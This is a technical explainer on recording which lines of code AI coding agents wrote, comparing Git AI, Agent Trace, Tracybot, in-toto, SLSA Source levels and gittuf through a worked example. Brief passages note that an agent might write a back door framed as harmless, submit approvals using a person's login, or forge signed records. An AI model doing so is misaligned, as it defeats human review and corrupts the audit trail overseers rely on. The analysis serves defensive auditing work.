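Trailers, account names and signatures apply to whole commits, so they can't separate Maya's lines from her agent's when one commit contains both. Thoughtworks (2026), a consultancy that reviews new software tools, noted in April that `git blame` can show that a line changed but not whether a person, an AI or both changed it.

Coding tools can count the lines they insert, but those totals don't show how much agent-written code remains, because people later delete or rewrite many of the lines. In July 2025 the programmer Aidan Cunniffe wanted to know how much of his code came from agents. The numbers on Cursor's and Claude Code's dashboards were never close to GitHub's count of the lines he had added. This led to Git AI, an open-source Git extension that reached version 1.0 that November. It records who wrote each line as the code is edited, then tracks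 the lines through later commits.

### How Git AI marks lines

Git AI depends on hooks in the agents' programs. Like a Git hook, an agent hook is a command that runs at a fixed moment. Git AI's hooks run just before and just after the agent edits a file or runs a shell command. According to Git AI's documentation and 1.0 announcement, the procedure on Maya's laptop would be as follows.

1. Just before the agent edits the parser, a hook creates a checkpoint, which stores the difference between the files now and at the previous checkpoint. Git AI marks that difference as human.
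2. The agent makes its edit.
3. A second hook creates another checkpoint, and Git AI marks the new difference as the agent's, along with the session and model.
4. When anyone commits, Git AI combines the checkpoints into a list of the agent's lines and attaches it to the commit as a Git note.

A Git note is a short text attached to a commit but stored separately, so adding one doesn't change the commit or its hash. Suppose Maya rewrites lines 21 to 28 before the first commit. The note on that commit would look roughly like this:

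```
src/date_parser.py
  session_1 1-20,29-40
---
{"schema_version": "authorship/3.0.0", ...}
```

The top part lists 32 lines under the session that produced them. The bottom part, which is shortened, gives the session's agent and model, its human author and a link to the full conversation.

Maya's 8 lines don't appear in the note. Another developer's program for reading these notes, tracevault_core's *gitai.rs*, counts any added line missing from the note as human-written. Under that rule, Maya gets credit for her own lines and for any agent lines that Git AI missed.

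In the running example, the agent commits first, so the first note lists lines 1 to 40 and the second commit has no agent lines. The command `git-ai blame` runs ordinary blame to find the commit that last changed each line and the line's number in that commit. It then looks for that number in the commit's note and shows the agent's name if it finds a match. The result is again 32 lines for the agent and 8 for Maya.

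Whether Git AI can record which lines of Tom's tests an agent wrote depends on which cloud agent he uses. Git AI lists Devin, Cursor's agent and the cloud versions of Claude Code and Codex as supported, but not Copilot's cloud agent. With a supported agent, the note on his commit would list lines 1 to 25 of the test file under a second session. If a commit has no note, Git AI can credit the whole commit to an agent when the commit's author matches a known agent account. An auditor could use the same account evidence without Git AI, but a squash merge can remove it.

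### Agent Trace

In January 2026 Cursor published a draft format for the same kind of information, which any vendor could use. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) defines a trace record, which lists files, the conversations that contributed to each file, and the line ranges that each conversation produced. Each range has a contributor of one of four types: `human`, `ai`, `mixed` (AI output that a person edited, or the reverse) or `unknown`. For the combined pull request, the main part of a record might look like this, with invented links and model names:

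```
"files": [
  { "path": "src/date_parser.py",
    "conversations": [
      { "url": "https://example.com/session_1",
        "contributor": { "type": "ai",
                         "model_id": "anthropic/claude-opus-5-5" },
        "ranges": [ { "start_line": 1,  "end_line": 20 },
                    { "start_line": 29, "end_line": 40 } ] },
      { "contributor": { "type": "human" },
        "ranges": [ { "start_line": 21, "end_line": 28 } ] } ] },
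  { "path": "tests/test_date_parser.py",
    "conversations": [
      { "url": "https://example.com/session_2",
        "contributor": { "type": "ai" },
        "ranges": [ { "start_line": 1, "end_line": 25 } ] } ] }
]
```

This record can list Maya's lines explicitly, but only as a conversation without a link. It has no standard field for her name or Tom's, because it identifies a contributor only by type and, optionally, model. Tom's instruction can therefore be traced only through the link to the session.

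To find out who wrote a line, Cursor recommends three steps:

1. Use blame to find the revision that last changed the line.
2. Look up the trace for that revision and file.
3. Find the range that contains the line.

The line numbers in a trace refer to the file as it was at that revision. If someone has since added a line at the top of the parser, the old line 30 is now line 31, and the tool has to look it up in the trace as line 30.

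In November 2026 the specification was still at version 0.1.0, with the status "RFC", or request for comments. The schema requires a version number with two parts, such as 0.1, so Cursor's own examples, which use 0.1.0, don't satisfy it. A record without a revision is valid, but the second lookup step can't find it.

con/serve's *git ai*, a guide for research software projects, lists Cognition, Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules among the draft's backers. In April, Thoughtworks saw early signs of adoption in the coding agents Cline and OpenCode, and also counted Git AI as an implementation. That last claim is doubtful, at least for the notes shown above, since they aren't trace records. The con/serve guide says only that the two approaches align and may converge on a common format.

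### After a squash merge, a reformatting pass and a copy

Both formats attach line numbers to a particular commit, so their attributions may no longer apply when Git replaces that commit. After a rebase, squash or amended commit on a developer's machine, Git AI compares the resulting code with the old attributions and writes a note for each new commit, usually within a tenth of a second.

Maya squashes the pull request on GitHub's website, so Git AI on her laptop takes no part in the merge. To keep the attributions, Git AI requires either its team version or an automated job on the hosting platform. If the project has one of these and Tom's agent is a supported one, the squashed commit gets this note:

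```
src/date_parser.py
  session_1 1-20,29-40
tests/test_date_parser.py
  session_2 1-25
---
...
```

The note covers all 57 agent lines and keeps the two sessions separate, which the co-author trailers could not do after the same merge. If the project has neither, the squashed commit has no note. The old notes may still exist, but `git-ai blame` won't find them because the main branch no longer contains their commits.

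Agent Trace leaves each implementation to decide how to handle rebases and merges. It offers an optional content hash, a short value computed from the text of a range, so that a tool can recognise the same text elsewhere. The hash covers the whole range. If the trace for the agent's first commit has one range, lines 1 to 40, then after Maya rewrites 8 of those lines, a tool can't use the hash to recognise the 32 she didn't touch. According to the specification's Cursor repository, projects that use Jujutsu, a newer version control system, can record the revision as a change identifier that stays the same through a rebase. Git has no such identifier by default.

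Now suppose Tom runs a formatter that changes the indentation of the whole parser. Blame attributes every changed line to his formatting commit, which has no trace, and the content hashes no longer match because the text is different. A reader of Agent Trace records can avoid this by telling blame to ignore the formatting commit. Git AI states that formatting doesn't turn agent lines into human ones, but not whether it can turn human lines into agent ones.

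The reverse could happen with Agent Trace if an agent runs the formatter. For scripts that write code, Cursor suggests comparing the files before and after the script runs and attributing the difference to the agent. Maya's 8 lines would then be attributed to the agent because their spacing changed.

Copied code is even harder to track. Suppose Maya copies a function from the parser into another file. If the function occupies exactly lines 29 to 40 of the parser, the copy's content hash will match the second range in the trace above. A function on lines 5 to 16 won't match, because it is only part of the first range. Git AI's developers promised in the 1.0 announcement that attribution would survive copying within a project. In April 2026 they removed copy detection from one part of the program because it was producing false gaps in the data, according to Git AI's *Changelog*, so it isn't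 clear whether a copied function still keeps its attribution. Git AI also doesn't yet follow a file renamed with `git mv`, which is a much more common operation.

### When an edited line stops being the agent's

Maya's 8 lines count as hers because she rewrote them. If she had only renamed a variable in each, most people would probably still call them the agent's. The tools differ in how much a person must change a line before it counts as that person's.

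| Tool or format | How it treats an agent's line that a person then edits |
|---|---|
| Git AI | Human, except after formatting; its commit summary also shows a "mixed" percentage |
| Agent Trace | `human` or `mixed`, with no rule for choosing |
| whogitit | A separate label for AI lines that a person edited |
| Tracybot | The agent's if the new text is similar enough to the old, otherwise human |

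whogitit, a tool for Claude Code, compares three versions of a file: the original, the agent's output and the final commit. This preserves the fact that two parties worked on a line, though not how much each contributed.

Tracybot is a research tool from the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology. It applies a numerical threshold to each changed block of code, as Albu, Araújo Veras Rosa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tracybot*. The measure is BLEU, which researchers designed for judging machine translations. In its usual form,

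BLEU = *b* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

where *p*ₙ is the share of *n*-word sequences in the new text that also occur in the old one, and *b* is a penalty for a new text that is shorter. If the score is above 0.75, the agent keeps the credit.

Suppose Maya changes the 70 in `if year < 70: year += 2000` to 69. Counting each symbol as a word, the line has eight words, and the four shares are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5. Their product is 1/16, which gives a score of 0.5, so she becomes the author of the line. If the block also included seven unchanged lines, with 64 words in all, the same edit would give a score of about 0.96, and the agent would remain the author. Users can also change the threshold, so two companies could report different shares of AI code for identical histories.

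### What the hooks miss

Git AI can record an agent's edit through a hook only if the agent has a hook and Git AI understands its output. An update can change either. Copilot's command-line agent and the Codex desktop program changed the names of their editing tools, and Cursor added a new one. According to Git AI, each change "silently left AI edits untracked" until its developers updated the tool. An auditor looking at commits from those periods might conclude that people had started writing more of the code.

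Bugs in Git AI have also caused it to miss lines that agents wrote. Git AI's *Attribution coverage and better prompt telemetry* (2026) reports an April fix to the program, which had been counting lines between an agent's edits as human-written.

Git AI misattributes pasted AI code, and an update can't easily fix this. If Maya copies a function from a chatbot in her browser, no agent hook runs, and the next checkpoint marks the function as hers. The tool won't correct this because Git AI's developers reject guessing authorship from the style of the code. The opposite error can occur if Maya saves her own change while the agent is running a long command, because the checkpoint after the command will probably include her change in the agent's work.

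Agents often change files through shell commands instead of their editing tools. Git AI can track these changes, but may miss files if the agent isn't working from the repository's top directory. Even when Git AI records a change, its attribution can be misleading. If an agent runs a program that generates a database script, Git AI credits the script to the agent, though the people who wrote the generator may have determined nearly all of the script's text. By default, Git AI ignores code generated by Google's Protocol Buffers tools, a common kind of generated file.

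### Sharing and changing the notes

Git doesn't include notes in an ordinary push or clone. Git AI synchronises them itself, but a colleague or auditor without it has to ask for them. The guide *using git notes for ai context* recommends two settings. The first makes Git fetch all notes:

```
git config --add remote.origin.fetch '+refs/notes/*:refs/notes/*'
```

The second setting uses `push` instead of `fetch` and makes Git push all notes. In both, the plus sign makes Git overwrite the destination even if it contains newer notes. With the second setting, Maya could erase notes that Tom had just pushed.

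Even without this setting, notes can go missing in very busy repositories. According to Git AI, at around 1,000 commits an hour, some pushes fail because so many developers are updating the same notes. The company now offers large customers a separate server for the notes, which solves the problem but means that a copy of the repository no longer contains the attributions.

Anyone with write access can also change a note. Maya could run `git notes --ref=ai edit`, delete the line for `session_1` and push the result. Her commit would keep its hash and valid signature, because neither covers the note, and the parser would look like her own work. Git keeps earlier versions of notes, so an auditor might find the change, unless she overwrote that history too. Rules that protect the main branch don't apply to notes.

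A signed attestation would make later changes to the note detectable. But *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) cautions that a valid signature doesn't show that a record is complete or that its claims are true. If Git AI missed 10 of the agent's lines, the signed note would still omit them.

### How accurate are the labels?

There seems to be no published measurement of how often these tools label lines correctly. Git AI's developers describe its method as "the most accurate, explicit attribution possible" but give no error rate. They run automated tests, including one that applies random sequences of rebases, squashes and similar operations and checks the result. Such tests can find attributions lost during these operations, but they can't measure how many lines the hooks missed in a real company's repository.

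The nearest thing to an independent evaluation is a survey in the Tracybot paper, run by the tool's own developers. Albu and colleagues showed 24 people screenshots of five situations and asked whether they agreed with the attribution. In four of the five, more than 83 percent did. The developers take this as support for their threshold of 0.75, but the survey measured opinion, and nobody compared the labels with a known record of who had typed what. The participants didn't use the tool, and 19 of them had at most two years of professional experience. Some found the choice between human and agent too simple for lines that both had worked on, and asked for a layered view.

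A proper test would record every keystroke and agent edit during ordinary work and compare that record with the labels after the merge. Until someone does this, a company's report that AI wrote "57 of 65 lines" is best treated as an estimate. Most known failures label agent lines as human, so the true share is more likely higher than lower.

### Prompts and privacy

Once a tool has linked a line to a session, it can also show the instruction behind that line, but the length of the excerpt matters. If Maya discussed three designs with her agent and then typed "go with the first option", that last prompt explains almost nothing, while the whole session may cover a day of unrelated work. Git AI first linked lines to sessions and now links them to individual tool calls. Tracybot groups the prompt that changed the code with the planning prompts before it (up to five for Claude Code and Codex)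 and shows the agent's full replies, so Maya could see which designs she had turned down.

These conversations can contain passwords, customer data and remarks that nobody meant to publish, so the tool keeps them outside Git, according to the README in Git AI's *git-ai*. An individual user's conversations stay in a database on their own machine, so Tom could see from the note that Maya's agent wrote a line but could not open the conversation. Teams can use a shared store, in Git AI's cloud or on their own servers, that removes secrets and personal information.

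According to the README, colleagues can read the transcripts in that store, but according to a later changelog entry, only the person who created a raw transcript can read it. Under the later rule, an auditor investigating Maya's parser would have to ask her for the prompts.

whogitit puts prompts in the Git notes themselves, after searching them for patterns such as API keys. Anyone who fetches the notes can then read the prompts without a separate account. But if the search misses a password, deleting the note later won't remove it from copies that other people have already made. Tracybot shares conversations through Git too, though it leaves out files that the developer never committed.

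Some participants in the Tracybot survey worried that employers would use such records to monitor developers. Git AI already sells something close to this, a team version with dashboards that show team leads their team's AI usage, pull requests and live activity.

OpenAI hired Git AI's founders in September 2026 to help customers measure the return on their Codex spending, according to Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), a summary of a report by The New Stack. Git AI still covers rival agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, and its code is open source, so outsiders can check how it counts lines. But a company that uses it to compare agents now relies on software from the maker of one of them.

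## How in-toto and the SLSA Source track describe a change

Git AI's notes are unsigned, and only programs that support Git AI's own format can read them. The in-toto framework defines a common format for signed statements about software, and the Source track of SLSA specifies which statements a hosting platform should issue about each change. Both allow information about coding agents, but neither has a standard field for it.

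### An attestation about one commit

An in-toto attestation has four layers. The predicate contains the claims, the statement ties them to a particular artifact, the envelope adds a signature, and an optional bundle groups several attestations together. If the platform wanted to attest that Maya merged the pull request after Tom approved it, the statement might look like this, with an invented predicate:

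```
{
  "_type": "https://in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "squashed commit",
      "digest": { "gitCommit": "e07b6a4..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "https://example.com/merge-record/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "branch": "refs/heads/main",
    "mergedBy": "maya",
    "approvedBy": ["tom"]
  }
}
```

The `_type` field identifies the version of the statement format. The `subject` identifies the commit by its hash, and the subject's `name` is only a label. A program uses the `predicateType` to determine what kind of claim the statement makes and how to read the `predicate`. Whoever defined that type decides what the `predicate` contains.

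The envelope usually follows the DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) format. It holds the encoded statement, a label for the statement's format and one or more signatures, according to the documentation for the security tool DevGuard.

According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, programs match an attestation to an artifact purely by digest, and one matching digest is enough if the subject lists several. For Git, a subject can contain both a commit's hash and its tree's hash. Two commits with identical files have the same tree, so a program that accepts tree hashes could apply an attestation about one commit to the other. An attestation about who wrote a change should therefore use only the commit's hash.

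The reader also has to ask whether the signer could have known the statement was true. GitHub records which account merged a pull request, but not who typed the code on Maya's laptop.

### The four Source levels

SLSA 1.2 grades how a project manages a branch. Each level applies from a particular revision onward and includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Main requirement | What the platform adds to the record |
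|---|---|---|
| 1 | The project uses version control | A verification summary for each revision |
| 2 | Nobody can rewrite the branch's history | Each change to a branch or tag, with its time and the account responsible, and source provenance for each new revision |
| 3 | The platform enforces the organisation's own rules | The rules in force when the branch changed |
| 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change | Evidence that the platform enforced this rule |

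At level 2, the platform must create the provenance when the branch changes, so that nobody can write a convenient account later. At level 3, the organisation chooses the rules, such as passing tests or signed commits, and must document what each one means. The platform must also show that each rule applied continuously. Switching off a signing requirement to merge Copilot's unsigned work, as safnet's author did, would break this continuity, and the project could claim the rule again only from a later revision.

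Level 4 of SLSA's Source track requires two-person review. In April 2025, after a working meeting on the track, SLSA (2025) reported that contributors had earlier put off this requirement because they couldn't agree on it. They brought it back because it was the strongest control against many kinds of source code tampering. Large companies often adopt two-person review early, but a project with one maintainer may be unable to, so the contributors made it the top level and kept the other three achievable for a single maintainer.

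These records begin too late to separate Maya's work from the agents'. Under SLSA, a platform may have nothing to attest about a revision on an unprotected branch, such as the one behind a pull request. In the running example, the platform would issue provenance for the squashed commit on the main branch but might issue none for the three original commits, which still show who did what.

### Source provenance and verification summaries

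Source provenance is the evidence about a revision, and a verification summary is a verdict based on that evidence. The summary has a fixed format, so a customer can check revisions from GitHub and GitLab with the same program. For the squashed commit, the main part might look like this:

```
"predicateType": "https://slsa.dev/verification_summary/v1",
"predicate": {
  "resourceUri": "git+https://example.com/maya/dates",
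  "verifiedLevels": ["SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_3"],
  "verificationResult": "PASSED",
  "verifier": { "id": "https://platform.example/checker" },
  "timeVerified": "2026-12-01T15:00:00Z"
}
```

The `resourceUri` identifies the repository, so a project that moves may be unable to use its old attestations. According to a draft of the SLSA Source track, attestations for earlier revisions would no longer match after a repository was transferred or renamed.

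The example stops at level 3 partly because the specification's list of permitted values also stops there, even though the track has a level 4. The list was probably written before level 4 was restored and mistakenly left unchanged.

SLSA leaves the format of source provenance to each platform because platforms work so differently, and requires only that they document what they issue. It defines provenance as including "who the contributors were", but no standard field records a contributor's type, the model, the prompt or the person who assigned the task. SLSA's examples of provenance include attestations for code review and test results, but the attestation that would describe the people and programs behind a revision is still marked "TBD".

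GitHub could copy `actor_is_agent` from its audit log into its source provenance and still follow the rules. GitLab could record the same fact under another name or omit it. An auditor comparing the two would first have to read both platforms' documentation.

In July, TODO Group (2026), an association of corporate open-source offices, listed much the same omissions. It said existing mechanisms may not fully capture, among other things, whether an AI generated or modified an artifact, which model was used, which instructions guided it and how closely people reviewed the result. The group discussed an "AI bill of materials" that would add this information to existing records, but did not settle its scope or terminology.

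In *content*, a draft change to the specification, SLSA contributor TomHennen considered making provenance optional. He suggested that other requirements already covered most of what people wanted from it. He closed the draft, and provenance remains a requirement from level 2.

### Can an agent be a trusted robot?

SLSA's roles distinguish people from programs. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation allows to propose and approve changes. A trusted robot is automation that the organisation allows to act "in explicitly defined contexts", provided nobody can unilaterally influence its identity or codebase. SLSA's examples of robots that might get an exception from a policy are Dependabot, which updates dependencies, and bots that move code between repositories.

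Maya's local agent fails this test because it has no identity of its own on the platform, and she can change its settings, instructions and software whenever she likes.

Tom's cloud agent comes much closer to qualifying, and on a literal reading it could. It has its own account, and neither Tom nor Maya can alter the program on the provider's servers. The provider can, but GitHub can also alter Dependabot, so SLSA evidently isn't meant to exclude every robot that an outside company controls.

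The definition covers the robot's identity and codebase but not its input. A malicious package release could lead Dependabot to propose a bad update, but Tom can't ask Dependabot to write a back door. He could ask a coding agent, which might comply, especially if he described the back door as something harmless. The same program under the same account can produce almost any change, depending on what one person types. If the definition is meant to prevent one person from changing the software alone, an agent that takes free-form prompts doesn't satisfy it.

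An organisation could narrow the agent's task until the agent qualified for the role. Suppose the agent runs every night with a fixed prompt, reads only files on the main branch and may change only the list of time zones. If two people must approve any change to the prompt and the agent's instruction files, no one person decides what it does. Its context is also explicitly defined, as the role requires. The model could still make a mistake, and the provider could replace the model between runs, so a careful organisation would probably want someone to review the output.

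Better evidence about the agent's own software would help only with the codebase condition. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* describes how an automated build can sign an agent's "card", a machine-readable description of the agent, and include SLSA provenance for it. A reader can then check which repository, commit and build workflow produced the card, but can't learn from this what the agent will do when given a new prompt.

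SLSA has no role for an agent that isn't a trusted robot, because its only untrusted role is for people. Morrison's proposed trailers, however, can record such an agent.

### Two-person review when an agent wrote the code

Level 4 requires either that one trusted person uploads a change and another reviews it, or that two trusted people review a change that somebody or something else uploaded. Because the rule refers to the uploader, applying it doesn't involve the question, which arises under PCI DSS, of whether Maya or her agent is the author.

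| Change | Who uploads it | Who must review it |
|---|---|---|
| Parser alone | Maya, or her agent through her account | Tom |
| Tests alone | Tom's cloud agent | Tom and Maya |
| Tests alone, with an exception for the agent | Tom's cloud agent | Nobody |

In the first row, Maya pushes the parser and Tom approves it. The rule is based on the assumption that two people have thought about the change, because someone who uploads code has normally written it. Here the agent wrote most of it. Maya did read the parser, but the project would still meet level 4 if she hadn't, and Tom might then be the only person who had read it.

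The tests need two human reviewers because the agent is not a trusted person. Tom can be one of them, even though he gave the agent its task. Code from an agent that uses Maya's account needs only one reviewer, so the rule is stricter for an agent with its own account. A developer in a hurry could avoid the second review by downloading the cloud agent's tests and pushing them herself.

The combined pull request is harder to classify because Maya opened it, but Tom's agent pushed one of its commits. If the platform counts Maya as the uploader of everything, Tom's approval is enough, and Tom, who requested the tests, is the only person required to review them. It is safer for both Maya and Tom to review the tests. SLSA also requires review of the final revision, so if the agent adds another test after Tom approves, someone has to review the updated version.

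A platform's approval settings may not make these distinctions. GitLab (2026) describes approval policies that apply to a merge request (its term for a pull request) whether an agent or a developer opened it. A project that always requires one approval from someone other than the uploader would therefore satisfy level 4 for Maya's parser but not for the agent's tests. To satisfy it for both, the project could require two approvals for every merge request or add a separate check for those from agent accounts.

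An agent's approval doesn't count towards two-person review. SLSA's draft of the track was more permissive and defined a trusted robot as automation that could propose or approve changes. Version 1.2 dropped that wording but lets an organisation give a trusted robot a permanent exception from a policy, including two-person review. The cloud agent therefore can't serve as the second reviewer of Maya's parser, but an organisation that accepts it as a trusted robot could let it merge its own tests without review. The verification summary has no standard field for such exceptions, so a customer who sees level 4 wouldn't know about the exception.

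The rule also depends on approvals coming from people. If an agent on Tom's laptop can use his GitHub login, the agent can submit an approval in his name, and the platform will count it.

### Recording agent authorship today

An organisation that wants to mention agents in its verification summaries can define its own properties. SLSA requires their names to begin with `ORG_SOURCE_`, or `ORG_SOURCE_INTERNAL_` if outsiders aren't meant to use them, and leaves their meaning to the organisation. A summary could then contain this line:

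```
"verifiedLevels": ["SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_3",
                   "ORG_SOURCE_AGENT_USE_DECLARED"]
```

A summary describes a whole revision, including its history, so a property such as `ORG_SOURCE_AI_WRITTEN` would not show whether an agent wrote the latest change. After one agent commit, every later revision of the project would contain AI-written code and carry the label. These properties are also supposed to show that the platform enforced a rule. `ORG_SOURCE_AGENT_USE_DECLARED` could mean that the platform rejects any pull request without a completed statement on AI use. A customer would learn that somebody completed the statement each time, but not what they wrote or whether it was true.

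Details of a particular change fit better in an attestation with a custom predicate. Patchwork, a tool that records what coding agents do, creates one for each successful commit if the user turns this on. The subject is the commit's hash, and the predicate describes the agent session. Patchwork keeps the signed envelope on the developer's machine and attaches a copy to the commit as a Git note, so the record has the same problems with sharing and squash merges as Git AI's notes. Because the record comes from the machine where the agent ran, an auditor also has to consider whether the developer or the agent could have used the signing key to create a false one.

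A third option is to copy commit trailers into a build's provenance. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* provides a script that collects `Assisted-by` trailers from the new commits on a branch and places them in a field called `myorg_ai_authoring`. SLSA permits such extra fields, and programs that don't recognise them can ignore them.

The signature then shows that the build workflow copied the trailers, which is useful if someone edits the history later, but it adds no evidence that the trailers were right. The script would also miss Claude Code's default trailer, which begins with `Co-Authored-By`. It looks only for commits that are on the current branch but not yet on the main branch, so if the project builds its package from the main branch after the merge, the signed record will contain an empty list. A reader could easily mistake the empty list for a statement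 that no AI took part.

### One proposed predicate, field by field

*Predicate Specification* (2026), a draft from May, has the most detailed design here for an AI-authorship record. Its `dev.pedigree/ai-authorship/v1` type covers who wrote a commit, which model generated the code, what instructions applied and whether a person approved the result. The table shows how its fields would apply to Maya and Tom's squashed commit.

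| Field | Value for the squashed commit | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| `schemaVersion` | "1.0.0" | Fixed |
| `authorship.kind` | `ai-assisted` | The alternatives are `human` and `ai-autonomous` |
| `authorship.humanShare` | 0.12, if it means 8 of 65 lines | An estimate, with no prescribed method |
| `authorship.humanApprover` | Tom's login identity | Room for one person |
| `agent.tool`, `agent.model`, `agent.modelProvider` | Maya's agent or Tom's | Room for one agent |
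| `execution.modeSlug` | Probably nothing useful | The name of a mode in one product, Bob |
| `execution.skillHashes` | Hashes of any skill files | Skills are reusable instructions for agents |
| `execution.agentsMdHash` | Hash of `AGENTS.md` | The project's instructions for agents |
| `execution.promptHash` | Hash of one prompt | At least two prompts led to this commit |
| `scope.filesTouched` | The parser and the test file | Git can already work this out |
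| `scope.riskClass` | `low`, `medium` or `high` | No criteria for choosing |
| `policy.satisfied` | true or false | If false, the project's automated checks must fail |

The format suits a commit from one agent better than a squashed commit. If the tests from Tom's agent had been merged separately, the `agent` fields would identify the agent and its model, and the kind would be `ai-autonomous`, with no human share. The kind is less obvious for the first commit on Maya's branch. The agent wrote all 40 lines, but at her request, on her machine and under her supervision, so two companies could label the commit differently and both claim to follow the draft.

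The hashes protect privacy, but an auditor can't recover a prompt from its hash and needs the original text to check for a match. Very short prompts are an exception, since anyone can guess "write a date parser", hash it and compare. The hash of `AGENTS.md` adds little if the file is in the repository, because the commit's hash already covers it. The separate hash is useful when the agent followed a version that nobody committed.

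No field identifies the person who gave the task. `humanApprover` is for whoever reviewed the result, so for the tests it might contain Maya's name even though Tom assigned the issue. There is also no link to a session log and no list of lines. People usually approve code after the agent has committed it, so to record the approval, the tool must either delay the attestation or issue a second one.

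The draft requires a signature and gives unsigned records no weight, but it doesn't specify who should sign. The best signer depends on the field. The platform can vouch for the approver and the agent's provider for the model, but perhaps nobody can vouch for the human share. In-toto allows several attestations about one commit, so separate statements from the platform and the provider would be more convincing than one record signed on Maya's laptop.

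in-toto maintains its own collection of predicates that its maintainers have vetted, and directs people with other needs to its open issues and pull requests. A shared AI-authorship type would be most useful there, because companies could then write one program to read records from many tools.

### Proposals for agents in SLSA

SLSA's public issue list also includes *Proposal*, in which razashariff suggested a separate set of levels for agents. An agent from an unknown source would be at level 0. Level 1 would require the developer to sign the agent's code and hash the definitions of the tools it can call. Level 2 would require an automated build system to build the agent and produce signed provenance.

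These levels would describe the agent as a piece of software. An auditor could use them to check that Tom's agent was a genuine copy of a particular product, with the expected tools and permissions, but not to find out which lines it wrote or who instructed it.

The issue is marked "Done" on SLSA's project board, but SLSA's published specification still defines only Build and Source tracks, with no levels for agents.

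Standard properties may be a more promising place for agent information. At the 2025 meeting, SLSA's contributors discussed properties that a project could claim separately from its level. Their example was a project where two people review every change but which doesn't yet meet the other level 3 requirements. The working draft for the next version lists "Verified Properties" for such claims. With a standard property for disclosed agent use, companies wouldn't each have to invent their own `ORG_SOURCE_` name, though someone would first have to define what counts as use.

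### Keeping the rules outside the platform with gittuf

All of these platform attestations require readers to trust the platform and its administrators. *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) points out that one privileged user can switch off a rule, push a change that violates it and switch the rule on again. The platform's log would show this only if nobody had tampered with it.

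Their system, gittuf, keeps the rules, a log and the approvals in the Git repository itself. Every participant signs their own entries, so any developer can check the history without relying on GitHub. Maya and Tom could write rules like these:

```
protect-main:   {git:refs/heads/main} -> (2, {Maya, Tom})
protect-parser: {file:src/*}          -> (1, {Maya, Tom})
protect-tests:  {file:tests/*}        -> (1, {Maya, Tom, CloudAgent})
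```

Each name stands for a signing key, and each number is how many of those keys must authorise a change. The agent may write tests but not the parser, and it can't help approve any change to the main branch. Changing the rules can also require several signatures.

A merge under these rules would work as follows.

1. Tom reviews the pull request and signs an approval. It contains the branch's name, the commit it points to now and the hash of the tree that the merge will produce.
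2. Maya updates the main branch from her machine, and her gittuf program adds a signed entry to the log with the new commit's hash. Each entry also contains the hash of the one before it.
3. Another developer's gittuf program fetches the change, finds the rules that applied at that point in the log and checks both signatures.
4. If one is missing, the program can mark the entry as invalid and restore the branch to its last valid state.

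Tom's approval stays valid after Maya squashes the commits because squashing doesn't change the merged files. The approval also refers to the branch's starting point, so nobody can reuse it later to return the project to an old state. Morrison's tree signatures don't prevent such reuse. The drawback of including the starting point is that Tom has to approve again if a colleague merges something else first.

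The log can also preserve some attribution that a squash merge removes. It records pushes to every branch, so if the cloud agent ran gittuf with its own key, its push to the pull request's branch would remain in the log after Maya squashed the commits. The entry would show which key pushed the tests and the hash of the original commit, but it would not record Tom's request.

gittuf's design document defines an actor as any party, "human or bot", with a unique signing key. As with signed commits, the key doesn't show whether Maya or her local agent used it, so the agent's work could satisfy a rule meant for her. Approvals have the same limit.

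Gittuf adds little time or storage. In tests on repositories as busy as those of Git and Kubernetes, Yelgundhalli and colleagues measured less than 4 percent extra storage and under 0.59 seconds to verify each push. Getting everyone to use it is probably harder. The merge button on GitHub's website doesn't run Maya's gittuf program, so she would have to change how she merges.

A GitHub app from gittuf makes this easier by recording pull request approvals as attestations, which projects can also use as evidence for the Source track. But the app detects approvals through GitHub's notifications, so a reader who relies on it has to trust GitHub again for the approvals.

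### Who uses the Source track

Neither GitHub nor GitLab seems to issue Source track attestations itself. Under SLSA's rules, a revision without a verification summary is at level 0. Maya and Tom's project on GitHub would therefore be at level 0 unless it added another tool, even if it protected its main branch, kept a perfect history and required two reviewers.

SLSA's contributors have built such a tool for GitHub as a demonstration. When someone pushes to a branch, an SLSA workflow determines the level and creates the provenance and summary for the new revision. Helper programs store and retrieve both as Git notes. The April 2025 review found that the approach was reasonable but that some controls might need new platform features.

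The project is still small. SLSA's *source tool* is listed as "in development", and an earlier package of the code came with a warning not to rely on it in production. ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, recorded the repository's latest changes in July 2026, when it had 18 GitHub stars, a measure of users' interest.

Some organisations use the levels as a guide without waiting for the platforms. All Things Open published one organisation's account of working through all four, with two-person review as its "gold standard". Its level 2 covered enforced controls and its level 3 covered signed provenance, but SLSA version 1.2 reverses the two. A claim of "Source level 3" therefore means little unless it states the SLSA version.

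Bloomberg is testing gittuf, including an extension that lets many repositories share one set of rules and receive updates automatically. Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues (2026), who describe the extension in *SourceFabric*, developed it with a large company that has hundreds of thousands of repositories. Such a company could set one rule for all its repositories that agents' keys never count as approvals, provided that its agents have their own keys.

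## Build provenance from commit to released package

People who install Maya and Tom's package download a file from a registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, and most never look at the repository. A source attestation is of limited use to them because it describes a commit and can't show that the file came from it. Build provenance is an in-toto attestation that links the finished package to the commit. SLSA's Build track grades how hard this provenance is to fake.

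### What the provenance contains

Suppose a hosted build service produces version 1.4.0 from the squashed commit. In SLSA's format, with invented addresses, the main parts of the provenance would look like this:

```
"subject": [
  { "name": "dates-1.4.0.tar.gz",
    "digest": { "sha256": "9b41d7c..." } }
],
"predicateType": "https://slsa.dev/provenance/v1",
"predicate": {
  "buildDefinition": {
    "buildType": "https://platform.example/workflow/v1",
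    "externalParameters": {
      "repository": "https://example.com/maya/dates",
      "ref": "refs/heads/main",
      "workflow": "release.yml"
    },
    "resolvedDependencies": [
      { "uri": "git+https://example.com/maya/dates",
        "digest": { "gitCommit": "e07b6a4..." } }
    ]
  },
  "runDetails": {
    "builder": { "id": "https://platform.example/hosted" },
    "metadata": { "invocationId": "run-4821" }
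  }
}
```

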